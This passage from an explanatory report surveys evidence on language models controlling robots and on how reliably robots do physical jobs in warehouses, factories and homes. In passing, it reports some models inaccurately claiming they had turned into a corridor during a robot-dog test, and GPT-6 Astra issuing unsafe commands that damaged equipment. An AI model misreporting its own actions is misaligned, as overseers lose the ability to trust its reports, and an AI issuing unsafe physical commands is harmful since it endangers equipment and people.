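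Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core series of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that this comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There were some signs of one in the more detailed records. The people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at one of the tasks about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit and some harm.

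Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the idea that novices need to see a movement as well as read about it, but doesn't prove it. Over the eight weeks, people using models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

Other studies are smaller or have no comparison group. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and repaired household products with instructions that AI tools had rewritten for them, and got fewer than half of the steps or tasks right. In *Generative Tutorial* (2026), a study of AI-made visual instructions, 24 people aged 20 to 32 followed fixed procedures in a prepared laboratory. The paper lists as a limitation that the study didn't test what happens when somebody departs from the plan, which is when a worker would most need advice.

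Tradespeople mostly use language models for the paperwork around the job. Chin (2026), in *‘AI-resilient’ job doesn’t mean AI-free, say workers*, interviewed several workers in Singapore in July. A plumber used AI to prepare quotations. The director of a waterproofing firm used it for inspection reports and proposals, but described the waterproofing itself as detective work because every building is different. A healthcare assistant used ChatGPT to translate for elderly patients, and pointed out that AI can't bathe anyone. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reports that the most immediate effect of software for field technicians has been less paperwork. These accounts are a better guide to how people use the tools than to what the tools could do, since a plumber with ten years' experience rarely needs to ask how to fit a pipe.

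Employers are more hopeful. *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a 'companion'* (Lichtenberg, September 2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects AI to reach factories and repair bays mainly as a "companion" that helps people do more complex work and gain expertise faster. Farley gave no measurements to support this forecast, and Ford has good reason to want it to be true because it has more than 10,000 skilled-trades workers and faces a shortage of them.

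In 2025 two Anthropic researchers described a much darker version of the same arrangement on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Trenton Bricken imagined AI systems that could do everything except physical work, directing people through earphones and camera glasses and drawing a box around whatever they should pick up next. Sholto Douglas added that people's main comparative advantage would then be "as fantastic robots". He thought the period might last about a decade, until robotics caught up, and called it "a pretty terrible decade". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed about the terrible part, because wages might rise if human hands were what all that cheap AI labour lacked. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, covered the interview in Fortune that June. (The article has Douglas predicting "a drop in white-collar workers". In the transcript he predicts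 "a drop-in white collar worker", an AI system that can take over an office job.)

For Bricken's scenario to work, the system has to notice a mistake while the person is making it. In a case from *Omni-Life* (2026), a November test of real-time assistants, a user asked a model called DuplexOmni to watch the assembly of a toy and speak up if anything went wrong. After 22 seconds the toy's digger arm was on backwards, but the model had commented only once, in the first second, and said nothing more. One failure by one model is little evidence of how often this happens. But the scenario also assumes that good instructions are enough for a novice to do useful manual work, and the laboratory trial, which used 2025 models, only weakly supports that assumption.

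## Can language models control robots?

Bricken's scenario needs people because an AI system without a body can't pick anything up. A robot could replace them, but it needs much more detailed instructions than a person, who doesn't have to be told how far to bend each knee to stay upright. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this detail language models could supply.

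They tested twelve models from five developers on several robot bodies. The simplest were toy balancing systems, such as a pendulum that has to stay upright. The others were a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and an arm with seven joints on a fixed base. All were simulated, but the researchers also tried some models on a real robot dog. The models controlled these bodies in one of the four ways described earlier: directly (by setting forces or small movements), through a program they wrote, through a policy they trained, or through a ready-made policy. Most combinations of model and task had 35 attempts, and the main arm test had 200.

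A composite score puts the results on one scale and averages them over every body and task, except the tests in which a model steers a legged robot through a ready-made walking policy. Scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is useful for comparing models, but it combines results from pendulums and humanoids, so it doesn't estimate the share of physical work that a model could do. The models' ranking also depends on how they control the robot. One of the toys was a pinball game that the researchers invented so that it couldn't be in any model's training data. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good policy for it, although it did relatively badly with the other methods.

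### Why direct control fails

A standing robot is unstable in the same way as a broom balanced on someone's palm. If its centre of mass is at height $L$ above its feet, and it leans by a small angle $\theta_0$ that nothing corrects, the lean after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and $\cosh$ is a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. For a height of 0.7 metres, $\tau$ is about 0.27 seconds, and a lean of one degree becomes 21 degrees within a second. At the 83 decisions a second that Berman and colleagues estimated for real-time control, the lean grows by only about a tenth of one per cent between corrections. A language model that manages 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second takes at least two and a half seconds over each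 reply, by which time the robot is on the floor.

The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model worked out its reply. The scores for the legged robots and the toys show how well the models could do if they answered instantly, which is much better than they could do with a real robot. The researchers did not pause the tests of the arm, because an arm on a fixed base can wait for a reply.

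Even with the clock stopped, the models often failed, so faster replies alone would not have been enough. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced by direct control but couldn't get it to stand up. No model got the humanoid up from the floor, either by direct control or with its own code. Programs worked better for the dog, and several models wrote one that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds.

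Newer models still have this problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, lasted about five seconds when it controlled a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports a test by the Galbot team in which Astra described a humanoid's movements in detail and a ready-made controller carried them out. Each reply had to contain 1,625 consistent numbers for half a second of movement. All five attempts at an obstacle course failed, although the simulator was paused during every reply. On the last attempt the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but ended 6.5 metres from the goal. Software trained to generate such movements reached the goal in 13 seconds.

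### Moving objects with an arm

A robot arm on a fixed base can't fall over, so it is a fairer test of whether a model can handle objects. Berman and colleagues tested models with such an arm on 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received pictures of the scene and force readings from the gripper, and replied with the gripper's next movement. The models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of attempts, and the best, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200.

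Newer models were much better at the early stages of a task. Opus 4.6 was far more likely than Opus 4 to reach, touch and grasp the right object. But the model must also carry the object and put it down in the right place, and a mistake at any stage can spoil the attempt. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

The most helpful visual aid was a small red cross on the picture from the gripper's camera, which the model could move to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success on a subset of ten tasks rose from 3 to 16 out of 50 attempts (6 to 32 per cent). A map of distances over the whole picture contained much the same information but made little difference. It seems that the model could work out reasonably well what to do with the plate but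 couldn't judge its exact position.

Ready-made policies helped more. The researchers paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. All the language models did far better this way than alone. On the 40 familiar tasks, however, MolmoAct did better still without supervision, because the language models replaced good movements with worse ones. Mythos Preview reduced MolmoAct's performance more than the weaker Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did, because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

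MolmoAct never completed any of the three new tasks by itself. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did slightly better, and Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of its attempts. The newer Claude models accepted fewer of MolmoAct's proposals on these tasks than on familiar ones, while older Claude models accepted them at about the same rate on both. Each model made only 36 attempts on the new tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

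### Finding the way

Walking is much easier for a language model if a ready-made policy moves the legs and the model only chooses speed and direction. The hard part is then knowing where the robot is. On eleven navigation tests, including mazes and finding the way back from memory, the best model scored 54 out of 100. Telling the models in words which way the robot was facing improved results for every combination of model and settings that Berman and colleagues tried. Most other aids did little or made results worse, although a camera view from behind the robot helped the two newest Claude models.

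The researchers also asked models to walk the real robot dog once around the office corridors, using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever help it got. Some passed the opening to the next corridor without turning. Others wrongly reported that they had turned into it, then turned again and headed the wrong way. In another test, Opus 4.6 identified a small bin in front of the dog but judged that it was safely to the left. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

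Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* split the job of finding and following a person indoors with a drone into five parts, and compared language models with software that engineers had written with the help of coding agents. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat that software on four parts when judged by its best of ten runs, and on three when judged by its average. On the real drone, it was better than the software at detecting and following a person. But it had built an inaccurate three-dimensional model of the office, and it flew the drone into a wall where it expected a doorway.

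GPT-6 Astra has since done well at navigation in simulation. In the Galbot tests it followed written English directions through unfamiliar buildings to the right place in 46 of 50 attempts, and beat five systems built for navigation. It was less efficient at searching for a type of object, often making long detours. The simulated robot moved in exact steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees, so the model didn't have to cope with slipping legs or turns that came out too short, as it would on a real robot dog in an office.

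### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues randomly assigned eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, to two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without any human steering. One team could use Claude and the other only the internet. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed.

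Claude's help mattered most for connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest of several ways to connect because of wrong advice online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. But that team was faster at some later steps, including writing a program to drive the dog. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came close. Its dog could find the ball, walk to it and push it, but not accurately enough to bring it back.

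In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues reported a second phase, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. When the researchers tried Opus 4.1 alone ten months earlier, it got stuck connecting to the robot.

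The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. With some practice, people steering the dog by hand had nudged the ball back, because they could see it rolling off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed the dog to fetch by itself, so the hardware was good enough.

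The speed-up of nearly twenty times compares a model with four people who were new to robotics, on four tasks that were mostly computer work: writing software and getting devices to communicate. This work still matters for physical automation because installation and integration make up much of the cost of a robot. But the comparison provides little evidence about handling objects, and the part of the project that required it remained unsolved.

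### A stronger model with the same tools

In autumn 2026, researchers found that a general model could do much more with a robot arm than the July results suggested. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how a member of OpenAI's robotics staff connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes soon after the model's release. After five tries, it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture.

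*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, from 2,100 attempts at 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms. Astra looked at camera pictures and chose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary planning software worked out the joint movements. Astra had no robot-specific training for the test, but it completed 22.5 per cent of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public ranking. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9 per cent with the same interface, so the difference must come from the model.

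Astra's narrow lead over the best of the policies, DM0.5, hides large differences between kinds of task.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra, success (%) | DM0.5, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Many steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Astra was good at working out what an instruction meant, and poor at fine control. It arranged number tiles to make the largest number in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 5 per cent for the best policy. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which one policy did 59 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only Astra got a written description of each task and how it would be scored.

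Tests on real robot arms show the same division. 机器之心 describes a trial in which Astra put a block into a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice out of 20. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because the model kept giving unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. By November, a newer version was doing better. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had previously done in this test.

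Models from other developers are similarly uneven. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to simulated robots through the same interface. The models scored between 86 and 99 per cent on following instructions but only 39 to 47 per cent on handling objects, where the leading robot policies scored 63 to 66. The researchers attributed most failures to a poor understanding of how to hold an object. Astra, for example, first gripped a pot at poor angles, but held it more steadily after they added advice about gripping it by both handles. A sentence of text could supply the missing physical judgement in that case, but other failures are harder to attribute to missing advice. In the Galbot tests, Astra could keep hold of a block in a robot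 hand but turned it far too slowly, and it couldn't rearrange the fingers as a purpose-trained policy did.

### The same model with better tools

Zhang and colleagues' result for Astra depended partly on the interface. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started from the same interface and changed it step by step, without changing the model or adding a robot policy. They scored each version on 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks, with partial credit for incomplete tasks.

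| Interface, with each change added to the last | Score out of 100 | Cost per attempt (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | |
| The model keeps all earlier pictures, not only the last two sets | 34.7 | 3.76 |
| Each movement stops after 0.8 seconds for another look | 38.0 | 4.94 |
| The robot reports what its grippers are doing | 39.8 | 5.51 |
| Software estimates distances from ordinary camera pictures | 42.4 | 7.74 |
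| The model can run code to calculate positions, with no limit on the number of decisions | 50.3 | 12.53 |

Stopping each movement early helped because the planning software occasionally sent an arm swinging across the table, and the original interface let the swing finish before the model saw anything. Adding estimated distances reduced the gripper's empty grasps from 41 to 16 in 42 attempts, although the estimates were sometimes wrong by tens of centimetres. The score on precision tasks rose from 12.7 to 29.1 over the whole series. Much of the model's apparent clumsiness was therefore due to the interface.

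More reasoning did not improve the score, which was 38.0 at medium effort and 37.4 at high. Examples of how to do a task did not reliably help either. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one demonstration of each task in pictures, its success rate on matched attempts fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent. With a demonstration in words, it fell to 12.9 per cent.

Models also do worse when tools are taken away. On ten simple tasks that Astra attempted once each, Huang and colleagues found that removing the description of the gripper's shape reduced successes from nine to seven and raised the average time from 32 to 68 minutes. *CaP-X* (2026) tested twelve models that wrote programs to control robots, and found that success rose when people supplied ready-made building blocks and fell when people removed them.

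The effect of adding a ready-made policy has also changed since July. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), Astra alone completed 46.7 per cent of simulated household, shop and factory tasks. One policy completed 49.2 per cent alone and 56.0 per cent with Astra. A weaker policy completed 41.4 per cent alone and 53.0 per cent with Astra. Supervision had made MolmoAct worse on familiar tasks but improved both policies here, though the models, tasks and policies were all different.

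The benefit of adding a policy depends on whether it suits the task. On ten two-armed tasks for which developers had tuned a policy, the Galbot team found that adding it raised Astra's success rate from 26 to 48 per cent. On simpler tasks that the policy had not been trained for, Astra succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts alone and 92 per cent with the policy. Yao and colleagues report that Astra often called on the policy for tasks the policy was bad at, and sometimes dropped an object when it took back control. Both Astra and the policies did poorly on tasks that required precise contact, where Astra's success rate alone was 11.3 per cent.

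Better interfaces can be expensive. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, an attempt lasts at most 20 seconds of robot time, so at 12.53 dollars an attempt, an hour of movement would cost more than 2,200 dollars, far more than a machinist earns in an hour. A ready-made policy reduces the cost by leaving the language model fewer decisions to make. Yao and colleagues found that such a policy more than halved Astra's use of text and images per successful task.

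### What "cannot do physical tasks" means

Whether a language model can do a physical task therefore depends on the model, the body and the tools. With the same interface, success differed about 25-fold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the *JustRUA* experiments, the score rose by two thirds with no change of model. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6 or 32 per cent of the same kitchen tasks, depending on whether it had a pointer. Time matters too, since a model may control a legged robot in a simulator that waits for it but be useless on a real one. Tests also differ in how much practice they allow. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a November test with a simulated humanoid, each model practises every task five times, then faces new scenes with only its own notes and code.

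Claims of success need the same detail, because a good interface contains skill that somebody else built into it. When Astra worked with a policy on the two-armed tasks, 86 per cent of the robot's movements came straight from the policy. An employer may not care which part of the system supplies the skill, but the distinction matters for Karvonen's argument that language models lack physical judgement, because a combined system can succeed without the language model having any.

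To clamp the bar in a machine shop, a robot arm would have to fit one object precisely against another, and Astra did worst on that kind of task.

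## What robots do reliably outside the laboratory

Most robots at work today run on software made for one kind of job, not on a general language model. They cover their costs because somebody chose that job carefully. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February survey for the research institute Epoch AI, summarizes what was known about the best robot for each of fourteen such jobs.

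The count includes only robots that perceive, decide and act without a person in control, which excludes most of the world's industrial robots because they repeat scripted movements. There were about five million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

Rivière and Denain looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer for each task, then put the task at one of five levels. Reliability is how often the robot succeeds, and how it fails. Speed is relative to a person, and cost includes practical limits such as battery life. Transfer is success with objects and places that were not in the training data.

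| Level | What robots have done | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting keys and other small objects, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish, watering plants |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled surroundings | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
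| Pilot deployment | Real work in a small area or with narrow duties | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things under water |

Eleven of the fourteen tasks mainly involve handling objects, and of these only warehouse picking had left the laboratory. The other three mainly involve getting from one place to another, and all of them had left the laboratory.

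### What 99 per cent means in a warehouse

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes goods out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person for the rare item it can't manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like these succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent.

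The difference between those two numbers is larger than it looks. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, describe the picking robots that companies tried to sell between 2015 and 2022. About 40 per cent of failed picks needed a person, who had to stop the line, and getting going again took around six minutes. The standstill for each hour of picking is then

$$D = n\,(1-r)\,h\,t$$

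where $n$ is the number of picks an hour, $r$ the success rate, $h$ the share of failures that need a person, and $t$ the minutes lost each time. Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour. With a success rate of 99 per cent, $D = 600 \times 0.01 \times 0.4 \times 6$, or about 14 minutes. At 99.9 per cent it is under a minute and a half, and at 99.99 per cent about nine seconds. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that 99 per cent was often not enough for the robots to pay, and that climbing from there to 99.99 was nearly as hard as everything before it. (A robot that puts the awkward item aside and carries on avoids most of the loss without picking any better, because $t$ falls almost to zero.)

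Humanoid robots have become faster at sorting parcels since the survey. In February the best evidence was a one-hour unedited video in which a humanoid from the company Figure turned parcels so that a scanner could read them. It got about 95 per cent right and was roughly four times slower than an average worker. In a later ten-hour test, Figure's robots took 2.83 seconds a parcel and an intern took 2.79, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. The robots swapped places about once an hour, so an employer would need more than one machine for each position.

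Rivière and Denain report that robots are three to ten times slower than people, and long working hours can make up for this only at the faster end of that range. They did not think speed was the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Over seven days, that is three and a half times a 40-hour week. A robot that is three times slower than a person therefore still matches one worker, but one that is ten times slower does about a third as much.

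### Why a warehouse suits a robot

A warehouse operator can choose the shelf height, the containers, the lighting and who is allowed near the robot. The robot then works in the same conditions for years. If it drops a box, the box is usually still there to pick up.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that fitting a new and unusual body-welding line into an existing car factory costs four to six times as much as the robots, though fitting a standard line may cost only about 70 per cent of the robots' price. Car makers can afford this because some plants build 2,000 cars a day, and an automated line can pay for itself in under two years.

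On a building site, the work changes the surroundings. A wall that was open yesterday is closed today, somebody else's materials cover the floor, and next month the crew is at another address. Builders use robots, but mostly specialised machines that do one step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. Thousands of driverless trucks already haul loads around remote mines with little supervision, so rough ground is not the obstacle. The trucks presumably have an easier job because they drive the same routes every day and meet few people.

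Small factories have a similar problem even when the site doesn't change. An April 2026 report from CUNY's journalism school quotes the manager of a Florida boat-anchor maker with four machinists, who sees no place for walking robots on the shop floor. In the same report, a representative of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls said that existing machines are good at doing one task 10,000 times, whereas a shipyard needs "10,000 things done just once". The shipbuilder has turned to Path Robotics, whose welding machines inspect each part and adjust to it. The start-up Trener Robotics sells software that lets people instruct ordinary factory robot arms in plain English. If products like these work, they will lower the cost of setting up a robot for each new job.

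### Keys, furniture and dinner

Tasks that need precision or many steps have proved much harder. Robots from Physical Intelligence can insert and turn a key in a lockbox and a door, but they take about five times as long as a person. Key insertion is one of a set of challenges known as the Robot Olympics, and the company's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average across all the challenges it attempted.

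The inventor of the challenge had expected the key to require a sense of force, but he told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the robots managed it with cameras and more demonstrations. This counts against Brooks's view that skilled handling has to wait for better touch sensors. But it doesn't show that the robots are reliable, and they weren't shown opening any other lock. Rivière and Denain suspect that the training covered those particular locks, because the robots turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole.

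The Chinese manufacturer CATL uses humanoid robots in a factory to push connectors into battery packs, and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes them hard for a robot to handle. But a production line can present the same kind of pack and connector repeatedly, so the robot doesn't have to deal with any others.

Robots can barely assemble furniture. The closest attempt Rivière and Denain found was a Berkeley robot that holds the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person does all the screwing. It can handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. To pass their test, a robot would have to build a dressing table it had never seen within four times the time a person needs.

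In cooking, a pair of robot arms called Zippy grills meat for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, but people peel and cut the ingredients beforehand. Excluding specialised kitchen appliances, no robot in the survey had made a pasta dish or a salad. None had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on what it could already cook. Speed was adequate, at a little over half a cook's. Mistakes do more harm in cooking than in parcel handling because food keeps cooking while the robot recovers, so a dropped spatula can spoil the meal.

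### Getting from place to place

Moving around tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but a gripper that is ten centimetres off misses the glass. Moving around also involves few of the contact forces that simulators get wrong, so skills practised in simulation carry over better to real robots. "The floor doesn't do anything," the head of one robotics company told the newsletter Understanding AI, explaining why humanoids can dance and still not do much useful work.

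Wheeled robots have delivered meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for about two years. They travel at roughly seven kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport, possibly along fixed routes. A small underwater vehicle called Hydrus films pipes and cables down to 300 metres. It costs about 45,000 dollars, while competing vehicles cost more than a million.

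Driverless taxis are the best-known example of robots working reliably outside the laboratory. They carry paying passengers through city traffic, a setting not built for robots, though the companies limit them to certain areas and sometimes have people monitor them. InternetUA points out that few other machines cope with surroundings like a city street. Taxis have the advantage of touching almost nothing except the road.

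### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Homes are hard for robots because the work involves handling objects and no two homes are alike. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90 per cent reliability would find a large market at around 20,000 dollars. A professional cleaner in the US charges an average of 175 dollars a visit, so a household that replaced a weekly cleaner with the robot would recover its price in a little over two years.

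In September 2026 Figure reported the largest test so far, in which its humanoids tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without pretraining on the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour, the same robot with the same training in the three tasks succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts. None of the test tasks made up more than 1.9 per cent of that collection.

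腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that, to pass Figure's trial, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in a living room, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, but had never seen these homes, toys, towels or bedclothes. The trial therefore tested whether they could do familiar chores in new places with new objects, not whether they could learn a new chore.

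A score for a whole task can't be compared directly with a score per parcel, because small errors add up, as they did in the machining plans. If a robot puts away each of 14 toys correctly 96 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it clears the whole room in $0.96^{14}$, or 56 per cent, of attempts. To clear it nine times in ten, it would need to put away each toy correctly about 99.2 per cent of the time. So household robots need nearly the same reliability per movement as warehouse robots, but in places that nobody has prepared for them.

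Figure's previous model needed data from the site where it would work. The new one did as well in homes it had never entered, with half as much data on the chores. This probably matters more than the 56 per cent. A warehouse company can collect data at a picking station once and spread the cost over millions of picks, but a firm that had to collect data in every customer's bedroom would pay again for each sale, and again when the customer's bedding changed. Rivière and Denain call transfer the main obstacle for this reason. They also list harder kinds of transfer that were still unsolved in February, such as handling an unfamiliar appliance, dried-on food, or a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

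Figure's robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Speed matters less at home than in a factory because owners can go out while the robot works. But they have to trust it alone, and at a 56 per cent success rate they would come home to an unfinished chore nearly half the time.

These are the company's own results on three tasks it chose. Independent tests are rarer and show worse results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put robots' failure rate on household tasks at roughly 88 per cent, according to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (April 2026). The two figures cover different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but success at three chores is little evidence of how robots would do on the rest of the housework.

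Independent testing is expensive because someone has to put the objects back in place after every attempt. RoboArena spreads this work among volunteers, who compare pairs of robot policies to produce a ranking like the one for chess players. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes signs that some teams have been gaming the ranking by volunteering as judges and then often leaving their assigned comparisons unfinished.

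### The people behind the robots

Some robots that appear to work alone have a person on call. 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for 20,000 dollars, or 499 dollars a month, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. It comes with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it on tasks it doesn't know. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

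A home robot service that relies on remote operators can still be worth buying. Its cost depends on how many robots one person can look after. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that factories with scripted robots already keep about one technician for every 12 to 20 machines. If a home robot needed help for six minutes in every hour, one operator could serve at most ten, and fewer in practice because several would sometimes need help at once. If it needed help half the time, the customer would mostly be paying for the operator's time.

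Personal care is further off. Salvador cites a review of 41 studies of robots in later life, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about safety. The studies cover many types of machine and aren't evidence that a humanoid sold for housework could safely turn a patient in bed.

### Humanoids on the car line

Car factories are the main place where humanoids have done long-term paid work. For ten months in 2025, a Figure robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It worked about 1,250 hours, an average of 29 hours a week, and moved more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve the plant's 5G coverage.

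By June 2026 BMW was expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and in Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW logistics executive who said in August that robots moving components from containers into trolleys are "still slower than humans". It also quotes Ben Armstrong at MIT, who thinks a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, while Agility Robotics is still pursuing legged designs. Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026) reports that Agility's new 129-kilogram humanoid, announced in September, is meant to move loads beside warehouse and factory staff.

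Humanoids on car production lines currently do work that a conveyor or a fixed arm could often do. Their advantage would be that a factory could move them to another job without rebuilding the line, but for that they need to transfer skills to new tasks just as much as a household robot does.

### How both estimates can be right

Rivière and Denain found robots in full commercial use for two of fourteen tasks. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimated that robots can do about three quarters of the physical work in American jobs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the fourteen tasks were chosen to test different skills. Nearly half are household chores, and the tasks are not weighted by the hours people spend on them.

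The two studies also count different machines. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff count an automatic car wash as a robot, while Rivière and Denain exclude anything that follows a script, which rules out much of what machines already do on assembly lines.

The rest depends on what "can do" requires, and laundry is a good example because robots have tried it under so many conditions.

| What the robot has to do | Result |
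|---|---|
| Fold uniform towels for commercial laundries | Dyna Robotics: over 200,000 in three months, 99 per cent acceptable |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence: 95 per cent success |
| Fold harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence: 75 per cent success |
| Fold towels, make beds or tidy up in a home it has never seen | Figure: 56 per cent success over the three chores |
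| Fold the full range of ordinary clothes as a commercial service | Nobody had deployed a robot for this by February 2026 |

A study that accepts any setting can conclude from the first row that robots can fold laundry. Rivière and Denain asked about a mixed pile of clothes and rated the task no higher than "validated in the laboratory". The answer also differs between an employer who accepts 75 per cent reliability and one who needs 99 per cent. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's figure is at the generous end of this range because it includes work that robots can do only in limited settings.

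How much of a job a robot can do also matters. Loki's robot can carry a bag of rubbish to the lift and out of the building, at about a tenth of a person's speed, but it can't tie the bag because it has only one arm. A building manager who buys the robot still has to send a person to every bin to tie the bag, even though someone who rates tasks one at a time can reasonably say that robots carry rubbish.

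Anthropic expects physical automation to appear first in transport and logistics, where robots already have a foothold, as Choi reports. The survey's production and pilot tasks are consistent with this. Whether a robot is useful in a machine shop depends on how many of each part the shop makes. Robot arms already load and unload machine tools in factories that make the same part all day, because each bar arrives in the same place and fits the same clamp. A shop that makes ten of one part and then five of another would have to set up the robot again for each order, and a machinist can often finish the job in less time than the setup takes.

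## How much knowledge work language models can do

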